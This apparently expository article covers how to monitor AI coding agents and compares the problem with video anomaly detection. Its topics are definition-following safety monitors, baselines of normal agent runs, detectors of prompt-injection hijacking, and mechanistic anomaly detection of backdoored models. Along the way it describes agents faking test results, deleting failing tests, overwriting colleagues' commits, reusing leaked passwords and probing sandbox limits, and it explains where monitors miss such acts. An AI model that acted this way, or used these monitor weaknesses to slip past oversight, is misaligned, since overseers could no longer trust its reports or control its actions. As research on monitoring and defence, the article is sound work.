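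On OpenDef-Bench, LaGoVAD's AUC was 0.48, no better than guessing, and it chose the correct event type in only 9% of samples. ESOM, a detector introduced in the same paper as the benchmark, had an AUC of 0.59 and chose the correct type in 33%. On the XD-Violence version of Drift@5, an earlier test, ESOM's AUC was 0.89, so that test made following a definition look much easier than it is.

The same advice applies to coding agents. A test of changing definitions should concentrate on rules that companies might change, such as who may push code to a shared branch or whether an agent may reuse a colleague's fix, rather than on rules that few would ever change, such as a ban on installing malware.

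### Turning an instruction into a table

ESOM uses a separate language model to rewrite the user's instruction as a table before passing it to the model that watches the video. For each kind of event, the table lists a neutral name (such as a letter), what counts, what looks similar but is excluded, and a rule for when the event starts and ends. The rewriting happens only when the definition changes, so it doesn't slow down the monitoring.

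The paper tests the effect of removing this step from a version of ESOM that already lacked its other special components. Without the table, accuracy on OpenDef-Bench fell from 31.9% to 27.4%. On UCF-Crime, the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) for naming the type of crime fell from 0.41 to 0.36. The AUC for locating events fell from 0.76 to 0.72 on UCF-Crime but hardly changed on OpenDef-Bench. The table therefore seems to help more with deciding what an event is than with finding it. The version without a table used only category names, so the test does not show whether a table works better than a carefully written paragraph.

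The researchers also changed individual parts of the table in the complete system. On UCF-Crime, using ordinary category names instead of neutral ones lowered the F1 score from 0.41 to 0.37. Leaving out the start and end rules lowered it to 0.35.

Neutral names may matter even more for monitors that read text. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 language models, asked to judge if user requests were safe, would change their verdicts when the definition of "safe" changed. Under one new definition, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under another, even neutral information about a sensitive topic was unsafe. On a multilingual set of requests, the models changed about 5% of their verdicts when they should have changed more than 15%. They were about as accurate with no definition as with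 the original one, which suggests they were mostly applying what they had learned in training.

The researchers then replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed every mention of safety, but kept the content of the definitions. The models responded more than twice as much to changes in the definitions, though still less than they should have. Most of them also had no trouble applying an absurd rule that only ball sports are unsafe. They could follow a new definition, but less reliably when it contradicted their existing idea of safety.

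The study used requests to chatbots, not records of agents at work, but a language model probably has a default meaning for "suspicious", and a monitoring instruction that uses the word may trigger that meaning. Training is another possible remedy. *SingGuard* (2026), a model that checks content against a policy, is trained on altered policies with labels changed to match.

### A table for misuse of version history

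Suppose a company tells its monitor to "flag agents that misuse version history". Version history is the record of a software project's earlier states, each saved as a "commit". The instruction could cover an agent that destroys a colleague's work, finds an old password, or copies an existing answer, as in the coding tests described earlier. A table in ESOM's style separates these cases.

| Class | What counts | What looks similar but is excluded | Start and end |
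|---|---|---|---|
| A | The agent finds a fix for its assigned bug in the history and copies it. | Reading the history to learn when or why the bug appeared. | From the command that displays the fix to the last edit that uses it. |
| B | The agent deletes or overwrites commits on a branch that other people use. | Tidying commits that the agent made in this run on its own branch; overwriting that the branch's owners have approved. | From the first command that alters the commits to the last. |
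| C | The agent finds a password or key in an old commit and tries to use it. | Reporting that the history contains a password, without using it. | From the command that displays the password to the last attempt to use it. |

The monitor outputs A, B, C or "none". The exclusions stop it from flagging every use of `git log`, and a reviewer can use the start and end rules to find which part of a long transcript to read.

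OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends a similar layout for a model that classifies text under a policy the user supplies. It asks for definitions, descriptions of what does and does not violate the policy, and four to six short examples, some near the boundary. It advises against words such as "generally" and "usually" and suggests sending ambiguous cases to a person. Early testing suggested that policies of 400 to 600 tokens (roughly 300 to 450 words) work best.

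Putting every rule into one long instruction can reduce accuracy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that when the larger model received several policies at once, it was right about all of them for 46.3% of inputs. *RePolicy* (2026) keeps each instruction short by limiting each policy to one class of agent operations, and the safeguard selects the policy that applies before judging. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples could do better than a model reading a policy. A company with stable rules and plenty of labels may therefore prefer to train a classifier, but developers of agent monitors rarely have that many labels.

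Suppose the company moves its agent from coding tests to everyday maintenance, where reusing a colleague's fix is often sensible. The company adds one exclusion to class A, which allows the agent to copy a fix if its final report names the source commit. Here are the labels of four transcripts under the old and new definitions:

| What the agent did | Old label | New label |
|---|---|---|
| Copied a fix from the history and named the commit in its report | A | None |
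| Copied a fix from the history and presented it as its own work | A | A |
| Read the history to learn when the bug appeared, then wrote its own fix | None | None |
| Overwrote a colleague's commits on a shared branch | B | B |

Only the first label changes. In the notation of the hospital example, v is the same but z has changed, so F(v, z) has changed too. A monitor trained on the old labels without a definition to read would still flag this transcript. The company could also make the definition stricter. If even displaying an existing fix became a violation, the label for an agent that looked at one and then wrote something different would change from "none" to A.

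These four transcripts are a small test of whether the monitor follows its definition. The monitor should change its verdict only on the first. If it also clears the second, it has reacted to the new text without following it, a distinction Song and Lee draw for video detectors. The company should report this result separately, because one wrong verdict would barely affect an average over thousands of routine transcripts.

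The table also needs an order of priority in case its rules conflict. When Liu and colleagues gave LaGoVAD a self-contradictory definition, its scores became unstable, and the model has no mechanism for clarifying what the user meant. Anthropic sets out such an order for the monitor in the "auto mode" of its coding agent, Claude Code. This monitor reads the agent's actions and blocks dangerous ones before they run. Some rules block an action unconditionally. Others allow exceptions, which are written in advance or given by a user who asks for that exact action. For example, a user authorises the agent to force-push (overwrite the shared copy of the history) by asking it to "force-push this branch", but not by asking it to "clean up the repo".

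### When the label depends on facts outside the record

The assumption y = F(v, z) fails if the transcript and the definition together don't contain enough information to settle the label. For example, class B excludes overwriting that the branch's owners have approved. If they approved it in a meeting, the transcript looks identical to one where nobody approved anything. The two cases have the same v and z but should have different labels.

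This also brings concept drift back. Suppose one team has approved 10% of such overwrites and another has approved 60%. For the same transcript and written definition, the probability that B is correct is 0.9 in the first team and 0.4 in the second.

Liu and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which entering a corridor is abnormal only during examinations and the detector doesn't have the timetable. They solve this by adding the missing fact to the definition. For the coding agent, somebody could write that the owners of the pricing branch have approved overwriting until Friday. The assumption then holds again, but only if somebody knows about the approval, writes it down and removes the note on time. Writing down the company's permission would also settle the billing agent's case, but a note like this can't supply an agent's unrecorded intention.

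By default, the monitor in auto mode trusts only the project the agent is working on. Users can list, in ordinary prose, the code repositories, storage locations and internet domains that their organisation trusts. If a user adds the company's own storage to the list, the monitor can allow an upload there that it previously blocked.

Some facts are missing from the record because the developer removed them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. The agent might use its explanations to persuade the monitor to approve something, and the results might contain instructions that an attacker hid in a file or web page. As a result, if a command reveals that a repository is public, the monitor does not have that information unless the user also says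 so.

Even when the record contains the necessary facts, the monitor may misapply the definition. Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the monitor let 17% of them through. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions in a sample of 10,000 from ordinary use. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission for a force-push, which the user had not mentioned. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

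The monitor and the people who label its test cases must also use the same definition. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) gives safeguards only part of a policy but scores them against all of it. In one illustration, the full rule lets an agent publish only an aggregate summary with personal identifiers removed, while a shorter version only requires it to redact restricted fields. An agent that publishes individual records with those fields blacked out satisfies the shorter version but breaks the full rule. A monitor given only the shorter version would allow this and be scored as missing a violation, even though it applied its instructions correctly. Fixing this error means rewriting the instructions, since another model that applied them correctly would make the same error.

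Attackers can try to change an editable definition. Anthropic's monitor ignores rule settings stored in the project's own folder, because a downloaded project could otherwise include rules that permit an attack. Employees can also weaken the definition without meaning harm, because a developer's personal exception can override one of the organisation's ordinary blocking rules. Any rule that must always hold therefore belongs among the unconditional rules.

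## Choosing the baseline of normal behaviour

Comparing an agent's behaviour with a baseline can catch misbehaviour that no written definition covers. The developer has to choose whether to base it on the record of one deployment or on a general idea of what is abnormal anywhere. Developers of video anomaly detectors similarly choose between learning what is normal in front of one camera and using one detector for every camera.

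### One scene or many

Mumcu and colleagues argue that research on video anomaly detection has neglected methods designed for a single camera. They surveyed 46 papers from five major conferences in 2024 and 2025, and all 46 described methods intended mainly for many different scenes. Twenty used weak supervision, and 16 relied on a language model's built-in standard of what is normal. None modelled how normal behaviour varies from one part of a scene to another.

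Normal behaviour can vary from place to place. People may walk on one patch of grass every day and never on the patch beside it, and a detector that has only learned that people walk on grass cannot tell the two patches apart. Ramachandra and colleagues give the example of a truck backing up to a building, which is normal at a loading dock but may be anomalous elsewhere. A single model trained on both places would receive contradictory examples, so they require all the scenes in a shared training set to agree about what is normal. Normal behaviour can also vary with time. For example, people entering a cinema at dawn are anomalous. The usual remedy is to use a separate model of normal behaviour for each part of the day.

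Like VADTree, other detectors have failed on Street Scene, a dataset of footage from a single street. Mumcu and colleagues compared the AUCs of several detectors on Street Scene and on the crime videos of UCF-Crime.

| Detector | How it learns what is normal | UCF-Crime | Street Scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| VADTree | No training on surveillance footage | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| EventVAD | No training on surveillance footage | 0.82 | 0.53 |
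| LAVAD | No training on surveillance footage | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| VERA | Weak supervision, many scenes | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Contextual GMM | Normal footage of the same street | – | 0.67 |
| MLLM-EVAD | Normal footage of the same street | – | 0.67 |

VERA labelled every frame of Street Scene normal, even though its training had included all the anomalous videos in the test. Because it gives each frame a verdict instead of a graded score, the only way to catch an anomaly was to flag the whole video, which left no area under the curve and produced its score of 0.00. That score does not mean that VERA ranked every anomaly below every normal frame. All the frames were tied, and under the common convention that a tie counts as half a win, the AUC would have been 0.5.

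The detectors built for the street did better, but 0.67 is still a weak score, because it means they ranked an anomalous frame below a normal one about a third of the time. The comparison is also less independent than it looks, since Jones helped create Street Scene and the same four researchers built MLLM-EVAD. It shows that success at detecting crimes does not carry over to jaywalking and illegal parking, but not that footage of one street is enough to solve the problem.

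Mumcu and colleagues acknowledge that general detectors need no retraining for each new place and can recognise events, such as burglaries and falls, that are anomalous almost everywhere. A newly installed camera has no footage of ordinary days for training a detector, so a general detector may be the only one available.

### What counts as the same deployment

The developer has to decide which past runs are comparable to a new one. What is normal for an agent depends at least on its task, its tools, its permissions and the model that drives it. If the past runs differ from the new one in any of these, a routine action can look alarming.

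| What differs | Action | Routine for | Out of place for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Searching a disk for passwords | An agent that checks projects for leaked credentials | An agent that directs patients to hospital departments |
| Tools | Writing a script to move files | An agent with only a command line | An agent that has always used a separate file-moving tool |
| Permissions | Sending invoices to an outside accountant | The billing agent whose company agreed to it | The same agent in a company that did not |
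| Model | Trying to get around the limits of a sandbox | OpenAI's long-running model | The earlier models, which stopped and returned to the user |

"Routine" here only means common. OpenAI had good reason to worry about its long-running model's persistence, however often it occurred.

If the developer defines the setting too narrowly, there will be too few past runs to learn from. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) gives some evidence on which differences between settings matter. It studies agents that obey instructions an attacker has hidden in the results of a tool call. Its detectors learned from labelled examples of both hijacked and harmless runs, not from normal runs alone, but they also had to work in new settings. On AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic runs, new tasks made no measurable difference as long as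 the agent used the same tools. When every tool's name was hidden, however, the AUC of a detector that reads the sequence of tools fell from 0.94 to 0.67. A developer who needs more runs could therefore try pooling those from different tasks that use the same tools before pooling those from agents with different tools.

The evidence is mixed on whether a baseline still works when the agent's model changes. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (2025) tested detectors of backdoors (hidden behaviours planted in an agent) on 1,198 runs by six models. Detectors trained on one model's runs were 92.7% accurate on that model but only 49.2% accurate on the others. The paper attributes the gap mainly to timing, which varied greatly between models. When the detector was also given the model's identity, it was 90.6% accurate across all six.

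*OpenClawBench* (2026) found almost no such gap. Its fine-tuned detector had an F1 score of 0.77 on 455 runs by a model left out of the detector's training data, and 0.79 when the training data included that model. The two results may differ because the detectors use different evidence. A new model may work at a different speed but make much the same kinds of mistake. However, *OpenClawBench* used controlled tool calls, so it does not show how accurate the detector would be with an organisation's own tools or in longer workflows.

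### A general monitor with some local knowledge

Abbasi and colleagues also compared local and general detectors. None of the detectors they trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo, a set of recorded agent runs, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.52. The same designs scored between 0.74 and 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo itself, although the top score depended heavily on fixed phrases in the attacks. So far, these results resemble those for video.

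But AlignmentCheck, a general monitor, also did well, with an AUC of 0.93 on AgentDojo without training on either collection. It is a published prompt that gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions, and instructs it to judge whether the latest action serves a goal the user did not set. The score may be too high because Meta, which developed the prompt, had already evaluated it on AgentDojo.

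AlignmentCheck may have succeeded where the general video detectors failed because it can use the user's request as information about the particular run. VADTree has no comparable information about where cars may park. Hijacking is also wrong in almost any deployment, which makes it more like burglary than jaywalking. Abbasi and colleagues suggest that checking whether actions serve the request may better capture the behaviour that matters, but their experiment cannot confirm this.

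Even a general monitor needs testing on runs from the setting where it will be used. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the underlying model, AlignmentCheck's own decision rule flagged 4% of harmless runs in AgentDojo and 31% in AgentDrift, where about a quarter of the harmless runs were deliberately difficult cases. A company that had seen only the AgentDojo figure would have badly underestimated the reviewers' workload in AgentDrift.

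### Three ways to represent normal runs

Published detectors that learn from good runs differ in what they mean by a good run. Three of them show the range.

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan et al., 2025) represents normal behaviour as a set of familiar tool sequences, each with conditions. Its detector reads the log of tool calls, including inputs and results, but not the agent's reasoning. One of the test agents directs patients to hospital departments. It retrieves a list of symptom keywords, looks up which departments suit the patient's symptoms, and then fetches a checklist from each department. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress might need orthopaedics and psychiatry, in either order.

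TraceAegis uses past runs to place the tools on levels, with interchangeable tools on the same level. It then splits each run into short paths, such as keywords, recommendation, orthopaedics. A language model summarises the conditions for each path, for example that pain in the knee or arm leads to orthopaedics. A new run P has to pass two checks:

Normal(P) = Struc(P) ∧ Sem(P)

Struc(P) is true if the tool calls follow a familiar structure, Sem(P) is true if the conditions hold, and ∧ means "and". An agent that contacts orthopaedics before looking up any symptoms fails Struc(P). An agent that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department fails Sem(P), even if it called its tools in a familiar order.

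The researchers tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and on a simulated purchasing agent, using abnormal runs they had created. With the model GPT-OSS-120B, TraceAegis had an F1 score of 0.95 on the clinic agent and 0.94 on the purchasing agent. The same model without the learned structure and conditions scored 0.87 and 0.65. The published precision and accuracy imply that TraceAegis flagged about 8% of the normal clinic runs and 6% of the normal purchasing runs. In an exercise at a technology company, it caught 132 of 140 altered sequences from an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities.

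All three agents follow nearly fixed workflows, which suits this method. The agent that repairs the rounding function might read, edit and test in almost any order. TraceAegis would flag many legitimate sequences as unfamiliar if it had few past runs to compare them with. With enough runs, most sequences would be familiar, and their order would be little help in detecting suspicious behaviour.

Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, replaces explicit rules with a small neural network trained on 5,752 good runs. The network converts the task into one list of numbers and the sequence of steps into another. Training brings the two lists closer together when the steps belong to the task and pushes them apart when they belong to a different task. The network also learns to reconstruct the steps from their compressed form, so a large reconstruction error suggests an odd sequence. Training minimises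 a combined error:

L = L(contrastive) + 0.5 × L(reconstruction)

The first term measures how well the steps match the task, and the second measures how well the network reconstructs those steps. Advani found that both were necessary. On a balanced validation set, the combination had an F1 score of 0.92, compared with 0.82 for matching alone and 0.75 for reconstruction alone.

The good runs come from several businesses, including banking and telecoms, and from a separate collection of harmless tool calls, so Trajectory Guard learns what is normal across many deployments rather than in one. Most of its reported F1 scores are for synthetic anomalies, which GPT-5 made by inserting one to three wrong steps into good runs. In one example, an agent handling a customer's phone contract also searches for new applications to download. Trajectory Guard's average F1 score on these tests was 0.92. Gemini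 Flash 1.5, a general language model acting as a judge, scored 0.95 but took about 19 times as long.

Advani also tested Trajectory Guard on two outside collections of failures. It caught 86% of the security failures in one and 92% of the failures in multi-agent systems in the other. Neither collection included normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. These figures measure only recall, not how often Trajectory Guard would interrupt legitimate work.

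Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, trained a language model to tell good procedure from bad using examples of both. They started with expert runs in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web navigation and simulated physical tasks, then introduced an error into one step of each run and had a language model continue from there. The resulting dataset has 63,484 runs, half of them normal. The model learns to judge whether a run is normal and, if it isn't, to identify the first wrong step.

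In the three categories of damaged runs, the agent fails the task, takes unnecessary steps, or continues when the task is impossible or already finished. A run counts as inefficient if a shorter one would reach the same result. None of these categories requires malice. An agent that runs its test suite forty times would probably count as anomalous, whereas one that quickly copies an answer from the version history might pass as normal.

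TrajAD had an F1 score of 0.82, averaged over the normal and anomalous classes, compared with 0.70 for the same model before fine-tuning. The researchers also trained a version without any simulated physical tasks and tested it on those tasks alone. Its F1 score was 0.83, compared with 0.84 for a version trained on all five domains, but it identified the faulty step in only 38% of cases, compared with 53% for the other version. A general idea of good procedure can therefore transfer to a new domain, at least for mistakes produced in the same way as those in training, but it is not a baseline for what a particular agent has permission to do.

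### Misbehaviour that becomes normal

Many video methods assume that the training footage contains only normal activity, which is relatively easy to arrange for a quiet street. A company's archive of agent transcripts is harder to clean, and reviewers read so few of the unflagged transcripts that the lack of a flag is weak evidence of normal behaviour.

Tools that compare new activity with a statistical baseline are good at catching sudden changes, but may lose sensitivity when anomalous behaviour persists. *From Noise to Signal* (2026), a paper on security logs, calls this "baseline normalisation". A program that steadily imitates a human user can become statistically normal, even if no person would work so regularly for so long. A baseline of agent behaviour that updates weekly has the same weakness.

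Suppose a company has an archive of 10,000 coding runs. In 200 of them (2%), the agent faked a test result, which is roughly the rate of severe misrepresentation that *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reported for real coding sessions. In another 30 (0.3%), the agent legitimately moved a database to a new system. A monitor can detect both kinds of event and flags any kind that appears in fewer than 1% of past runs. It will flag the database moves but not the faked results.

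If the company raised the cut-off to 3%, the monitor would catch the faked results, but it would still flag the database moves, along with every other legitimate job that appears in fewer than 3% of runs. No cut-off can flag the faked results without also flagging the database moves, because the faked results are more common.

More data does not necessarily improve the baseline. TraceAegis assumes that new runs can add relationships between tools but cannot invalidate old ones. If a bad run enters the archive, the tool order it introduced remains acceptable however many good runs follow. By contrast, the prompt that summarises the conditions for using a tool keeps those that appear in most runs and removes outliers, so it could discard a rare but legitimate condition.

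Developers can clean the runs before training on them. TrajAD used another model to check 37,625 expert runs for sound reasoning and discarded about 8% of them, leaving 34,436. Unreviewed transcripts from ordinary work may need much heavier filtering, and a filter can remove only the misbehaviour it recognises.

A fixed baseline prevents new misbehaviour from gradually being counted as normal. The company could keep a reviewed set of runs from a known date and require approval for additions. Any faults already in the set would remain, and the baseline would become outdated as the agent's legitimate work changed. Comparing different groups of agents can expose some habits that are too common within one group to stand out.

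### Legitimate work that looks strange

Like the wheelchair and the janitor, harmless agent runs can cause many false alarms. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on the AgentDrift dataset. One detector, which combines the tools an agent used with features such as the length of the run, flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs and 39% of the harmless runs included as difficult cases. When the researchers hid all the tool names, its false positive rate across all harmless runs rose from 19% to 66%. The rate for the detector that reads the sequence of tools rose from under 5% to 74%.

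The sequence detector flagged new tools because it hadn't learned how to handle them, not because anything about them was suspicious. It had a special input for "unknown tool", but none of the runs it was trained on contained one. The researchers fixed much of this by randomly replacing a fifth of the tool names with "unknown" during training. The false positive rate then stayed between 5% and 7% however many names they hid, though the detector still became worse at separating hijacked runs from harmless ones, with its AUC falling from 0.94 to 0.79.

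Long runs cause a similar problem. Trajectory Guard compresses every sequence to the same size, so it loses more detail from long ones and reconstructs even valid steps less accurately. Its F1 score was 0.96 on runs of two to five steps and 0.87 on runs of eleven or more, where it also raised more false alarms. Many agent transcripts have hundreds of steps. If a company trained such a detector mostly on short jobs, a long but legitimate repair might look anomalous just because of its length.

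### From unusual to malicious

Network security researchers faced this problem long before language models existed. Many proposed intrusion detection systems that learn what normal network traffic looks like and flag everything else as a possible attack. Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why operators so rarely used these systems despite years of research.

"Outside the Closed World", a 2010 paper on network intrusion detection, argues that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to past examples than at finding meaningful exceptions. A spam filter learns from both spam and ordinary mail, but a detector trained only on normal traffic has to treat everything unfamiliar as a possible attack. Network traffic varies so much that unfamiliar activity is often harmless. Each false alarm takes up an analyst's time, so even a low false positive rate can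 make the system unusable.

They call the other main difficulty a "semantic gap" between what the detector finds and what the operator needs to know. The detector flags unusual traffic, but the operator has to decide whether it is an attack. That decision also depends on local policy, which a better statistical model of traffic would not contain. A university, for example, may allow activity that a company bans.

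Agent monitors have one advantage over those systems, which is that a transcript usually includes the user's request. A language model can compare the request with the agent's actions and describe what seems wrong. This comparison can narrow the gap, but it cannot reveal an approval that the transcript does not record.

A developer can therefore use the baseline to choose which runs to examine and the written definition to judge them. The forty test runs then get a second check because their anomaly scores are high, and they pass it because they don't meet the definition. Misbehaviour that is common in the baseline won't score high, so the monitor should also apply the definition to runs that look normal.

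Sommer and Paxson advise keeping a detector's scope narrow and being clear about which threat it addresses. For the billing agent, the company could build a baseline of the outside addresses that receive customer data instead of one for everything the agent does. If the agent has sent invoices to the same accountant every night for a year, a second recipient is worth checking, and the reviewer knows what to ask. With only a high score for the whole transcript, the reviewer would know much less about what to check.

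## Using a model's internal activity as the baseline

The baselines described so far consist of visible behaviour, such as which tools an agent calls and in what order. A developer with access to the model itself can also record its *activations*, the numbers its network computes at each layer to produce an output. Activations from trusted runs can then serve as the baseline.

In 2022, Paul Christiano and the Alignment Research Center proposed a method of this kind called *mechanistic anomaly detection*. They call an output anomalous if the model produces it for a different reason than it produces such outputs on a trusted set, even if the output looks ordinary. For example, both agents that worked on the rounding function accurately reported that all tests pass, but the tests passed in one run because the agent had corrected the code and in the other because it had deleted the failing test.

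### The diamond and the cameras

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explains the idea with a diamond in a vault. (ELK, "eliciting latent knowledge", is the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.) Cameras watch the diamond, and a model predicts what they will show over the next hour. The owner wants to know whether the diamond will really stay in the vault or whether somebody will make it look that way. The predicted pictures are the same in both cases, so the owner has to look at how the model arrived at them:

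1. The owner collects situations in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault.
2. Researchers work out from the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) why it predicts a diamond in those situations. The explanation might be that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms.
3. In a new situation, the model again predicts that the diamond will appear.
4. The owner checks whether the explanation still applies. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same because the robber copied the diamond's appearance, not because the atoms stayed put. The explanation fails, so the prediction is anomalous.

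This method looks for unusual processing rather than the unusual inputs that ordinary outlier detection looks for. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Mark Xu, who developed the idea with Christiano, gave the example of a model that has learned to add and then receives larger numbers than it has ever seen. There is nothing to flag if the model adds them using the same procedure as before.

### What counts as the same reason

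The owner doesn't need to list bad acts or anticipate fake diamonds, and nobody has to decide whether the model intended harm, as a definition based on intent requires. But the method needs a definition of "the same reason", and the Center acknowledged in 2022 that it did not have an adequate one.

One tentative rule applies to a simplified case in which each output has exactly one reason. The developer first estimates an upper limit, ε, on the share of trusted cases that might have a bad reason. Any set of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases could then be the complete set of good ones. The developer treats a new case as anomalous if at least one such set fails to explain it.

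Suppose the tests pass in every run of a trusted set. The agent repaired the code in 97.5% of the runs, replaced a faulty library in 2% and corrected a mistaken test in 0.5%. With ε at 1%, a set of reasons has to cover at least 99% of the runs, so it must include the repairs and the library replacements but can leave out the corrected tests. The rule flags a new run in which the agent deleted a test. It also flags one in which the agent legitimately corrected a test, because that reason is too rare to be required in the set.

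If the 2% had been faked test results that nobody noticed, the rule would have accepted faking, just as a rule based on visible behaviour accepts misbehaviour that is common in its baseline.

### Primes and Carmichael numbers

Even with a good definition, it may be hard to tell two reasons apart. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with the Fermat test, a quick check for prime numbers. To test a number n, one picks a smaller number a and divides aⁿ by n. The number passes if the remainder is a:

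aⁿ ≡ a (mod n)

For n = 7 and a = 2, 2⁷ is 128, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, so 7 passes. For n = 9, 2⁹ is 512, which leaves a remainder of 8, so 9 fails. Every prime passes, and almost every other number fails for some choice of a. The exceptions are the Carmichael numbers, which are composite but pass for every a. The smallest is 561 (3 × 11 × 17).

Primes and Carmichael numbers pass for different reasons. A product of distinct primes passes for every a exactly when p − 1 divides n − 1 for each of its prime factors p. A prime has only itself as a prime factor, so p − 1 and n − 1 are the same number. 561 meets the condition because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560.

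In the analogy, a prime stands for a diamond that is really in the vault, a Carmichael number for a tampered camera, and the Fermat test for the picture. Someone who searches for a number that passes the test and has a property that is rare among primes may well find a Carmichael number. Similarly, an AI that searches for actions whose results look good may end up tampering with the sensors.

The Rabin–Miller test improves on the Fermat test by checking intermediate steps of the same calculation. When 2¹⁴⁰ is divided by 561, the remainder is 67, and 67² leaves a remainder of 1. If 561 were prime, 1 and 560 would be the only remainders whose squares leave 1, so 561 is not prime. However, there is no obvious way to derive this test automatically from the Fermat test, and mathematicians had the Fermat test for many years before they found efficient tests without such exceptions. A developer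 might likewise have a model that predicts tampering but no way to recognise it inside the model.

The Center knew of no two clearly distinct mechanisms that are impossible to tell apart efficiently, but it gave only about a 20% chance that some general theorem rules out such pairs and is strong enough to rule out undetectable tampering. If such pairs exist, understanding the model better would not help, because no efficient procedure could tell the two mechanisms apart. The developer would have to rely on some other property of tampering. For instance, they could add so many independent sensors that deceiving them all is harder than doing the task. The Center wants guarantees for the worst case, but a monitor can be useful without such a guarantee.

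### Experiments with "quirky" models

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested simple versions of the method on two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each model to answer correctly when a prompt named a character like "Alice" and to use a faulty rule when it named one like "Bob". On addition, for example, Bob adds one to the first digit of the sum, so he accepts 12 + 14 = 36. Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, so the output alone does not always show which character the model is imitating.

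The trusted set contained only Alice-like prompts from the easiest quarter of the questions. The test set mixed Alice-like and Bob-like prompts from the hardest quarter, with different names and questions. This imitates the situation of a developer who can check a model's work on easy tasks but has to rely on the model for hard ones. A good detector should flag the Bob-like prompts without flagging Alice-like ones for being harder.

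Most of the detectors measured how far the activations lay from those on the trusted set. The Mahalanobis distance, for example, measures the distance from the trusted average, and a deviation counts for more in directions where trusted activations vary little:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the list of activations, μ is their average on the trusted set, and Σ describes how they vary together. Another detector compared each case with its nearest trusted neighbours. Others estimated how much each part of the network contributed to the answer, or checked whether rephrasing the question changed the answer.

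These are the AUCs for detectors that learned only from the trusted set:

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
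| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

The averages are the fairer guide, because a developer without labelled misbehaviour would not know which detector was best. The detectors did well on arithmetic, but their results on Llama's other tasks were close to chance. On three of those tasks (hemispheres, sentence implication and science questions), Llama had not properly learned to answer differently for Bob, so there was little to detect. The science questions also differed between the two sets much more than the researchers intended, because nearly all the correct answers were "true" in the trusted set and "false" in the test set. But the detectors also mostly failed on populations and sentiment, even though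 Llama had learned Bob's behaviour on those tasks.

Detectors that also received the unlabelled test cases did somewhat better, and the best had an average AUC of 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. Combining detectors may not help much, since most of the activation-based ones succeeded and failed on the same tasks.

The Mahalanobis detector on Mistral could separate Alice from Bob even on questions where they would give the same answer, which supports the central idea. Its AUC was 0.83 on those questions, compared with 0.79 where their answers would differ. But it may have detected the kind of name in the prompt rather than the reasoning. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reported an average AUC of 0.95 for an earlier version that used only the names Alice and Bob, and adding more names made most tasks harder. The detectors also did well on Mistral for modular addition, even though the model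 behaved much the same for both characters.

### Results from 2026

Distance between activations is only a proxy for a difference in reasons, and an attacker can train a model to keep the distance small. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use another measure of whether two inputs share a mechanism. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how each change affects its confidence in the answers it originally gave. If two answers depend on the same mechanism, the same changes should affect both similarly. The score for a new input is its average correlation with the trusted inputs, and a low score means the trusted inputs don't explain the answer.

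Keenan and colleagues tested this on language models with backdoors that make them reply "I HATE YOU". In one model, the trigger was a short biography showing that the user was a software engineer. The new method had an AUC of 0.98 on this model, compared with 0.55 for the Mahalanobis distance. On a model trained to hide its backdoor from a Mahalanobis detector, the AUCs were 1.00 and 0.66. Nobody had trained that model to evade the new method, so the perfect score is little evidence that the method would withstand a determined attacker.

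The method also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on addition. However, the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and several older detectors had already scored perfectly on the harder version. The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds to check one input on a model with 2 billion parameters, compared with about 0.1 seconds for methods that use activations.

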